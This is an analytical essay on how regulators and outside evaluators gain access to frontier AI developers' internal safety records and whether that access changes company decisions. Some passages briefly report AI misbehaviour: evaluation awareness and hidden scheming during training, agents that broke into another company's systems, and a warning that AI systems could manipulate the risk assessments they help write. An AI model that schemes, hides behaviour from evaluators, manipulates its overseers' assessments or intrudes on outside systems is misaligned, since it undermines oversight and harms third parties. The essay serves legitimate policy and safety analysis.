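# Regulator access to frontier AI developers' internal safety records and its effect on internal decisions

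## Internal safety records, who reads them, and the decisions they feed

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. These companies test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and monitor how the models behave once staff and customers start using them. This work produces test scores, logs, incident reports and memos for or against a release, some of which outsiders see.

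The usual argument for letting inspectors see the rest is that the public and the government would learn more. Access may also change the company. Managers who expect an inspector to read their files might keep better records, learn more from them and decide differently. They might also stop writing things down. Nobody has measured which of these happens when a regulator (a public body with legal powers over the firm) inspects an AI developer. It is also unclear whether any gain depends on credible enforcement, meaning a real likelihood that a bad finding will hurt the firm. The evidence comes from theory, other industries and a few AI cases in 2025 and 2026.

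### What the files contain

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, list the records that an evaluator working inside a developer would want. Regrouped by who produces them, they look roughly like this:

| Record | Contents | Usual author | Decision it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results and transcripts | Scores on tests of dangerous abilities, with the full text of each session | Testing teams | Whether a model has crossed a danger threshold |
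| Agent logs | Step-by-step traces of models doing the company's own coding and research | Software, automatically | How much freedom models get inside the company |
| Incident reports | What went wrong, when someone noticed, how staff responded | Engineers and security staff | Repairs, pauses, tighter limits |
| Risk reports and safety cases | An argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable | Safety specialists | Further training, internal use, release |
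| Decision records and board minutes | Who approved what, and why | Advisory groups, executives, boards | Later review of the decision |

A test score is hard to interpret without notes on how the test was run. In its published history of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some evaluations in the policy's first year left out basic elicitation. Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance on a test, for instance by letting it reason step by step or by keeping the best of several attempts. Without it, a dangerous model can look harmless. Anthropic thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. An internal Capability Report recorded the weakness, but someone who saw only the scores would have had no reason to ask about it.

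Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, sort safety information by what it can prove. Structural information, such as organisation charts and policies, and procedural information, such as descriptions of how tests and controls should work, show what a company intends to do. To find out whether the company does it, a reader needs operational information, such as interviews and incident records, or technical information, such as system logs and raw test results. They give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting firm that in 2017 had risk registers and written incident policies but left known security holes open, which attackers then used.

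### How a finding reaches the person who decides

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house specialists assess the risks and draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues critique it. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. Those two decide whether the assessment is adequate and how it should affect development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, are told promptly afterwards. Their approval is required only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose.

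OpenAI also leaves the decision to its chief executive. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, test results go into a Capabilities Report and planned protections into a Safeguards Report. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee whose members the leadership appoints for one-year terms. The group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. Either can decide without the group, but the board may reverse the decision. The company keeps the reports and the group's reasoning on file.

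OpenAI is replacing this version, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The status of the preparedness team, which does the assessing, is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, but according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI maintains that it still exists.

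Internal safety findings sometimes affect the decisions they are meant to inform. OpenAI first judged that its model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, and after further evaluations it announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that the model had done so. Under the 2025 framework, a Critical rating calls for extra safeguards during development as well as before release, so the test result changed what the company had to do. This is a favourable case, because the rule already existed and the result was hard to overlook, and the account is the company's own.

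Other findings get lost early, in some cases because nobody notices the event. Charnock and colleagues point to cyber incidents during Anthropic's own testing that at first went undetected. Employees may also notice a problem and keep quiet; the same researchers expect that some may tell an on-site evaluator about concerns they have never raised with management. The volume of records is a further problem. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for trouble, which suggests that no human will read most of the entries.

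Large companies in other industries have standing internal audit teams to catch such losses. The auditors check whether the firm's controls work and report directly to the board, so the managers under review cannot filter the result. Gomez and colleagues trace the practice to the 1930s and describe it as standard in listed companies and finance. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing their risk controls and to report the results to the board or its equivalent. But at the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance at frontier developers went beyond particular models and security certificates to cover governance or compliance with the companies' own safety frameworks. Anthropic's policy provides for regular internal reviews and a roughly annual outside review, but the outside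 review covers only whether the company followed its procedures.

Internal audit would not transfer easily to frontier AI developers. Auditors typically review high-risk areas once a year, while Gomez and colleagues estimate that major model releases are about 110 days apart. People who understand the models well enough to audit the controls may also have helped design them. Internal audit is still the right baseline for judging an inspector. If a competent internal auditor would have found the same gap, managers learned nothing from the regulator's visit that they could not have learned internally, though the visit may have given them a reason to close the gap sooner.

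### Testing, reading, publishing and stopping

Arguments about outside oversight of AI often slide between four different things.

*Testing a model* means giving it tasks, usually through a remote interface, and scoring its responses. Most outside evaluation so far has been of this kind. It shows how the model behaves under test but not how the company uses it internally, and it can miss what happened in training. Charnock and colleagues cite a stretch of training for OpenAI's o3 in which the model's rate of voicing awareness that it was being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20%. They add that signs of scheming can appear partway through training and be invisible in the released version. A reader of the training records might catch signs that a tester with only the finished model would miss.

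Here, "inspection access" means reading records and questioning staff. It can establish what the company knew, when it knew it and what it did next. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains that public documents are a poor substitute because they rarely give the precise conditions of a test or reveal whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Logs also omit events that the monitoring software misses, which is a good reason to combine reading records with interviews and live tests of the company's systems.

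Published records reach everyone but usually contain less information. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends summaries for the public and confidential detail for regulators and trusted third parties. Anthropic already publishes a redacted Risk Report and shares the full text with at least 200 employees.

None of these necessarily brings the power to stop a release. GovAI observes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's Risk Reports allow the company to signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high and proceed anyway. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that embedded evaluators, private reviewers with access close to an employee's, began work there in November 2026. Whether a finding by such reviewers halts anything depends on whom they can take it to and what that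 person or body is able and willing to do.

### The chain from access to decisions

The argument that inspection improves a company's own decisions depends on three steps: access must lead to better records, those records must leave managers better informed, and better-informed managers must make different decisions. Any step can fail while the others hold, so each needs its own evidence.

To see how inspection affects records, one would compare files from before and after it began, checking whether transcripts are complete, whether test reports disclose their weaknesses, and how long incidents take to be logged. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2005 finding by Vinten and others that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, but this general finding is limited evidence about record-keeping in an AI company. Inspection could also make records worse, because staff may censor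 themselves or move delicate conversations to channels the evaluator cannot see. Lawyers may also worry about creating written records, since a US federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Counting logged incidents would not settle the matter, because a rise could mean more trouble or more honest logging.

Managers' knowledge is harder to observe. To measure it, researchers need predictions by managers that can be checked against later results. For listed companies, they can use management forecasts, which are firms' published predictions of their own earnings. An AI developer could create an equivalent by having executives write down, before staged attacks on the company's monitoring systems, what share of the attacks the monitors will catch. If their predictions became more accurate after inspections began, and the exercise had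 not become easier, that would be decent evidence that they had learned something.

A postponed release, an added safeguard or narrower permissions for models working inside the company would be signs that regulator access had affected its decisions. But it is hard to show that the company would have chosen differently without that access. Dated drafts help, especially a release plan from before the inspector's visit that can be compared with the plan the company carried out.

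Regulators can also change decisions without changing what managers learn from internal records. An inspector may discover something that was in no file and tell the managers, or managers may delay a release because they fear a penalty, while knowing no more about the model than before. Both could make the public safer. If the regulator never punished anyone, the improvement from fear would presumably disappear, but the improvement from knowledge might remain.

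Public reports are easy for researchers to obtain, but they measure what a company discloses rather than what its managers know. When Anthropic disclosed its weak elicitation, outsiders learned of a problem that an internal report had already recorded, so the disclosure may have taught managers nothing new. A company might also learn a great deal from an inspector and, on legal advice, publish less.

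### How researchers isolate an effect

Comparing developers that admit reviewers with those that do not would be misleading because, as Charnock and colleagues note, companies may be more willing to commission a one-off review when they expect a favourable result. Following a single company over time is not much better, because so much else changes too.

A natural experiment avoids the problem of choice because it affects some firms and not others for reasons unrelated to their conduct. For example, a diplomatic agreement may let an agency inspect firms in one country but not in its neighbour. Researchers often analyse such events by difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change over time in the unaffected firms from the change in the affected ones.

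Suppose inspections begin at 50 companies but not at 50 others, and the outcome measured is the share of serious incidents that reach a senior manager within a week.

| Companies | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected | 40% | 60% | +20 points |
| Not inspected | 45% | 55% | +10 points |

The estimated effect is (60 − 40) − (55 − 45) = 10 percentage points. Looking only at the change in the inspected companies would have given 20 points, and comparing the two groups only afterwards would have given 5.

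The estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that the inspected companies would also have gained 10 points without inspections. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether the two groups followed similar trends in earlier years. The assumption fails if, for example, the agency picked companies that had just had an unusually bad year and would have recovered anyway. Spillovers can also distort the estimate. If 4 of the 10 points gained by the uninspected group came from companies improving in case they were inspected next, the true effect on the inspected companies is 14 points. Assigning inspections by lottery addresses the selection problem but not the spillovers.

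### Why audit and banking are only analogies

Most of the measured evidence comes from company audits and bank examinations, neither of which directly tests the effect of regulator access at AI developers. The audit evidence is even less direct because the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US body that inspects the auditors of listed companies, examines the auditor's files, so any benefit reaches the company's managers through the auditor.

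Inspectors in these fields can check a file against settled accounting, auditing or banking rules. In AI, Brundage and colleagues describe even the standards for how companies should work with outside assessors as nascent, and Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what good risk assessment is. Without a standard, an inspector can still check whether a company did what it promised, but it is much harder to judge whether the promise was adequate.

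Outcomes are also easier to measure in finance than in AI safety. Companies report earnings every quarter and borrowers repay or default, so researchers can check managers' beliefs against what happened. The catastrophes that frontier developers try to prevent are rare or have never happened, and a year without one may reflect luck. Near misses are more frequent and could be used as a substitute measure, but only if staff log them consistently.

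Anthropic's policy warns that once AI systems can automate research, they may do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, and that reviewers should then consider whether the systems have manipulated it. Bank examiners have no experience with this kind of manipulation, although they have long dealt with bankers who shade the truth.

There are thousands of listed companies and banks but only a handful of frontier AI developers, which limits what anyone can learn from studying the developers directly. With five firms, a new chief executive at one of them could hide any effect of inspection, and no statistical method would reliably separate the two.

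## What outsiders may see today: laws and company agreements

European officials can now order a frontier developer to hand over documents and fine it for refusing. American states mostly receive reports that the companies write themselves. Private evaluators probably read more internal material than any other outsiders, and they have access because a company invited them.

### European powers to demand documents

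The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. For the first year, the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees those models, could only engage with developers informally. On 2 August 2026 it gained powers to compel them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as a sequence that escalates from requests to orders.

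Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can require any provider to supply technical documentation, summaries of training data, model reports and other compliance material. If the documents are not enough, or if the Act's Scientific Panel issues an alert about a systemic risk, Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate the model itself. It can appoint independent experts and demand technical access, including to source code. Under Article 93 the Office can order a company to add protections or, at the extreme, to withdraw or recall a model. A company can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can then make legally binding.

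Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies whether a company breaks the rules, ignores a request for documents or denies access for an evaluation. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million for withholding its files.

These powers give only partial inspection access. An official who sends an Article 91 request has to know what to ask for, and company employees choose which documents to send in reply. The Commission can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer, but only if someone notices the problem. An Article 92 evaluation mainly tests the model. Beforehand, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue", the closest equivalent to an interview, in which it can ask about internal testing and safeguards.

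In March, *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported on draft procedural rules that would deepen the Commission's technical access by letting it inspect model weights (the numbers a model learns during training) and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Providers would get at least 14 days to respond to preliminary findings. Inspections like these would reveal a great deal about a model, but not necessarily what the developer's managers knew about it.

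The EU's code of practice also commits its signatories to report serious incidents to the AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it, but Meta has not. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for lab staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), lists the deadlines for the first report: two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The reports must trace the chain of events and the root cause. Because someone in the company has to work out what happened and write it down, managers could learn more about incidents even if no official reads the reports closely.

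The code also expects signatories to engage a private evaluator for each new frontier model, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. Kodama and Chen note that the evaluator should get adequate documentation, which may include earlier test results, and that the recommended access is at least 20 business days before release.

Whether companies take any of this seriously will depend on how the AI Office behaves. Christoph compares the situation with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the largest platforms' duties taking effect, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, yet Christoph believes that platforms began treating compliance as more than a formality, though this is an observer's judgement rather than a measured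 effect. The team behind those cases was also larger and had years of experience in competition enforcement. The AI Office's unit for the riskiest models is small, and the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

Under the Commission's guidelines, companies that decline to sign the code can expect more requests for information than those that sign. This is a sensible way to encourage signatures, but it will make the effect of the requests harder to study, because the companies questioned most will be those that chose not to sign.

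### What American states receive

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have stricter duties, including publishing and following a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation for breaking their framework, failing to report an incident or making a prohibited false statement. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold and 0.02% for one with ten times the revenue.

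Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Large developers also send the Office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

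A summary of an assessment contains much less information than the assessment itself. If a company tested a model without proper elicitation, as Anthropic did in some early evaluations, it could honestly report a reassuring result in the summary without giving officials any sign that the test was weak. The duties Kodama and Chen describe do not give officials a general right to read the test notes or question the person who ran the test.

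Employees can give outsiders some of the information they otherwise lack. SB 53 protects employees responsible for risk assessment or management if they take evidence of a specific and substantial catastrophic danger to the state attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and give monthly updates to anyone who raises one. Through this channel, managers can learn of a warning that a supervisor would prefer to withhold. It still depends on an employee recognising the problem and deciding to report it.

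In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the basic design of California's approach. Because companies hold most of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies gain ways to verify their claims. But they conclude that, to improve verification, California must strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

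The state can also seek internal records through a lawsuit, in which a court can order a company to produce original documents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta cited 80 incidents that in his view showed a "loss of control". In one of them, the Hugging Face incident, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of a company that hosts AI models. But a lawsuit produces documents after the damage is done, and lawyers control their release, so it is a poor way for managers to learn about a problem in time to fix it.

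New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to California's law, with a more detailed framework and a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The trade publication The Paypers reported in November that fines will reach $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois has gone further by requiring independent audits under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must commission audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The auditors could compare a company's promises with its records, but they would pass a company that faithfully followed a weak framework.

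### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in the US Congress, H.R. 9925, would open more of the original records, mostly to private reviewers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In September it was waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be eligible for a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

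The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bases a developer's duties on its size. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. Such a developer would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. The auditor would get timely access to the records, staff and systems needed for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company could require the auditor to read sensitive material on company premises without taking notes or copies.

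"Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organisation. The verifier would judge both whether the company keeps its word and whether its protections are good enough. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is very loose. Two honest verifiers could read the same files and disagree completely because one expects the model to help cure diseases and the other doesn't.

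The timetable is more promising. At least every six months, the verifier would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so managers could not soften it first. The company would have 14 days to tell the verifier in writing what it intends to do. The verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough, and by day 30 the company would have to send the government an account that includes the opinion. Over several years, this would create a dated record of what managers learned and how they responded, which researchers do not now have for AI companies.

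Under the bill, the Attorney General and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, could request the verifier's unredacted report and its supporting materials. That authority would not let them read the company's other files. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment if something seemed to be missing, for example after a serious incident. The bill is unclear about what officials would receive from the annual compliance audit. One clause gives them a redacted report even when they request it, while another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

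Denying a verifier access could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately. A 100-day refusal could cost $100 million, still well below the EU maximum of €300 million for a company with €10 billion in turnover. The bill's penalty clause for very large developers covers denied access, missing responses and misrepresentations, but does not list failure to carry out a fix the verifier recommends. Later regulations might change this, since the Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

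Stronger action comes only when a catastrophic risk is imminent. The verifier must then refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. According to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan), a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary makes a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million per day. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to have tools for closing gaps earlier. This objection seems right, because most findings will be worrying but won't show an imminent risk, and a company could respond to those in writing without changing anything.

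The bill would also stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting obligations for catastrophic AI risk. Its sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, so passing it would replace most of the American arrangements described below.

| Law | Who can read original records | What reaches the government | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI Office, for documents it requests | Requested documents, incident reports, model access | August 2026 |
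| California SB 53 | No outsider by right | Incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | No outsider by right | Incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditor hired by the developer | At least the published audit summary | January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Auditor and, for the largest firms, a licensed verifier | Verifier's full report and supporting materials, incident reports | Still a bill |

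### What companies have agreed to

President Trump and leading AI executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September 2026. The signatories were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The accord lists independent evaluation among four safety measures, but Reuters reported in October that it does not specify how the evaluations should work. Trump called the accord "morally binding". A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the White House's displeasure, but not a fine.

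Some developers voluntarily gave outsiders access to records before the accord. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and reviews developers' risk claims, reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk in October 2025. According to METR, Anthropic gave it unredacted internal documents, answered questions in writing and let it interview key employees. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

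In October 2026, Anthropic put evaluators inside the company. Reuters, citing Anthropic's announcement, reported that the company is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic may require redactions, which the evaluators can dispute publicly. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and nearly the same access as an employee.

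METR is the only organisation in the top tier so far. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. UA.News reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risk. This is close to the inspection access a regulator might want, because an evaluator can follow up on something odd without first negotiating for each document.

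Customer data, model architecture and legally privileged information stay off limits. The exclusion of privileged information may matter most, because companies often ask lawyers to direct investigations of serious incidents, partly to keep the findings confidential. If Anthropic did this routinely, METR could see the original logs but not the company's frankest account of what went wrong.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first agreements, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The company published an outline of the terms, and some of the evaluators published their own accounts. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

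| Evaluator and company | Subject | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and practices | No customer data, model architecture or privileged material |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Conditions on using what employees say |
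| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | A broader review of monitoring awaits agreement on scope |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of the company's own alignment tests | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' inner workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's engagement with OpenAI is the longest of those with a published length. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six of its staff to spend four months at OpenAI, looking at training, evaluations and internal use. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in a post on thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms, under which it cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to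 confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

OpenAI also approves the list of employees whom Apollo can interview. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This rule is unlikely to reassure an employee who has a complaint about a manager. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told the station that none of the four has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak with people who are not on the list and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

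Transluce's six-week review begins in early December. Its staff will examine selected alignment tests, a large number of transcripts and safety case documents. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI granted or refused. Transluce will also give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over the company will see them even if the public version has little detail. This may improve internal decisions more than a longer public report would.

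METR's agreement with OpenAI is narrower than its agreement with Anthropic. METR sets its own priorities within the selected training run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope falls short of the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed. Goodfire's engagement looks more like technical help. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what its assessors examine. Mowshowitz is more favourable to the project and considers all four assessors credible, but notes that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This omission is serious because an evaluator could spend months studying the quality of a test without learning whether anyone with authority had acted on the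 result.

Companies can also decline voluntary testing. In September 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from pre-release testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had worked with the company before. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the decision caused concern within the British government. Because the arrangement was voluntary, the Institute could do little in response.

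### Who controls publication

When METR published its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. METR (2026) said this was because it had received sensitive information under a confidentiality agreement. Evaluators had long accepted such terms to get access.

Anthropic and OpenAI changed their promises in September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this description fitted all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of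 reports. By 8 October Anthropic's position had apparently softened, and a week later it announced that it could not veto METR's findings.

More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter calling for evaluators to have independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The evaluator METR separately proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions.

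Companies have a real reason to worry about trade secrets. The way a developer trains its model may be its most valuable commercial secret, and it may also explain why the model deceives people. Publishing that explanation would reveal the secret, but without it readers have to take the evaluator's conclusion on trust. Apollo's agreement handles this by letting OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not of findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI could still interpret "confidential" too broadly, but it would have to expect Apollo to complain publicly.

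A company can influence outside evaluators without relying on a contract. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's invitation. Reuters reported that they changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report after OpenAI's feedback, and that OpenAI redacted nonpublic information. The two nonprofits stood by their findings, but acknowledged that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after future incidents had affected their judgement about drafting and redactions. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this, because their access wouldn't depend on an invitation.

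Publishing an evaluator's report can reduce what the company learns from it. If a company knows that everything an evaluator sees may become public, its lawyers will want to limit what the evaluator sees. Managers could learn more from a confidential report because the evaluator could see more. But a confidential report is also easier to ignore, unless it goes to a regulator or a board that will insist on a response.

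### The case for supervisors with discretion

*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues for oversight closer to bank supervision, in which regulatory staff have powers to gather information and considerable freedom in deciding how to use them. The article accepts that this is risky, because supervisors can have real power with limited accountability. It would allow supervision only where no other form of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of discretion, and supervision could work. It concludes that frontier AI developers meet all three conditions.

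The argument for giving supervisors discretion is strongest where nobody can write the right rule in advance. A company can learn to satisfy a law that requires a quarterly summary, but a supervisor who reads an odd entry in a log can ask for the rest of the log, then ask to speak to the engineer who wrote it. This only helps if the supervisor can recognise an odd entry, which is where the article's third condition becomes hard to meet.

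Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has moved some way towards mandatory access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside frontier labs, and would let the government block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established firms would shape regulation to suit themselves. That suspicion is reasonable when a chief executive proposes rules for an industry that includes smaller rivals, but it is not evidence about whether inspectors would find anything useful.

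Staffing is a more practical objection. Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the permanent examiners regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, replied that banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Krell expects the six people with employee-level access to spend most of their time keeping up with the same volume of documents that employees receive. A government agency would have the same problem, and might have to recruit from the same small group of experts as the companies and the evaluators.

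Giving more people access to safety records also raises the risk of a leak. To reduce that risk, companies have discussed having employees observe embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two labs simultaneously. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about unreleased models, and they use codenames (METR, 2026). Even so, METR's *Updates* record two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The FRONTIER Act would exempt verification reports from freedom-of-information requests and allow companies to impose reasonable security rules on verifiers.

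Technical tools can remove some of the conflict. MINT Research describes a pilot in which, according to researchers at Google DeepMind, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", so the company can't prepare its model for the test. Incident reports are harder to protect this way because the sensitive part may be what the reader needs.

Political independence is a problem for any supervisor inside a government department. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary and could issue an emergency order without that official's agreement. The bill would require written reasons for the order, give the company an expedited hearing at which the Secretary must justify it, and allow court appeals. These are decent protections against an official who does too much, but they offer little protection if an official receives an alarming report about a politically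 favoured company and does nothing.

Outside reviewers are funded in different ways. METR relies on donations, and companies supply it with model access and tokens, the units in which they meter model use. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so funding is not its most pressing problem. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would hire their own compliance auditors. They could not make payment depend on the result, and neither side could have a financial interest in the other, but a developer could presumably replace an auditor it found too strict the following year.

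Competition between verifiers could make this worse, since customers may prefer lenient ones. To address this, the bill would revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved prove inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Losing the licence is the main threat to verifiers, because the bill protects them from lawsuits over catastrophic harm except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

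Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for grading audits. Grades would be useful because companies can currently use the term "independent assessment" for both a six-week review of selected tests and a standing team with an employee's laptop. A board member or minister reading the press release might not notice the difference. Brundage now leads AVERI, an auditing organisation that launched in January 2026 and endorsed the Illinois bill.

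## Theory: why inspection can inform managers or discourage them from testing

An inspector who reads a company's files will usually learn something, and there are decent reasons to think the company's managers might too, even though they could have read the files themselves. Most of the formal theory, however, concerns the risk that a firm will run fewer tests if it expects someone to read the results.

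### How managers might learn from an inspection

Some of the learning could happen before the inspector arrives. To prepare, someone has to find the transcripts behind each test score, match them to the release decision and track down anything missing. Suppose a summary reports that a model failed at a hacking task, but the transcripts show that the test software crashed in half the sessions. Whoever assembles the file will find this and can rerun the test. But preparation can also make the file neater without teaching anyone anything, as when an engineer writes up the reasons for a decision three months later.

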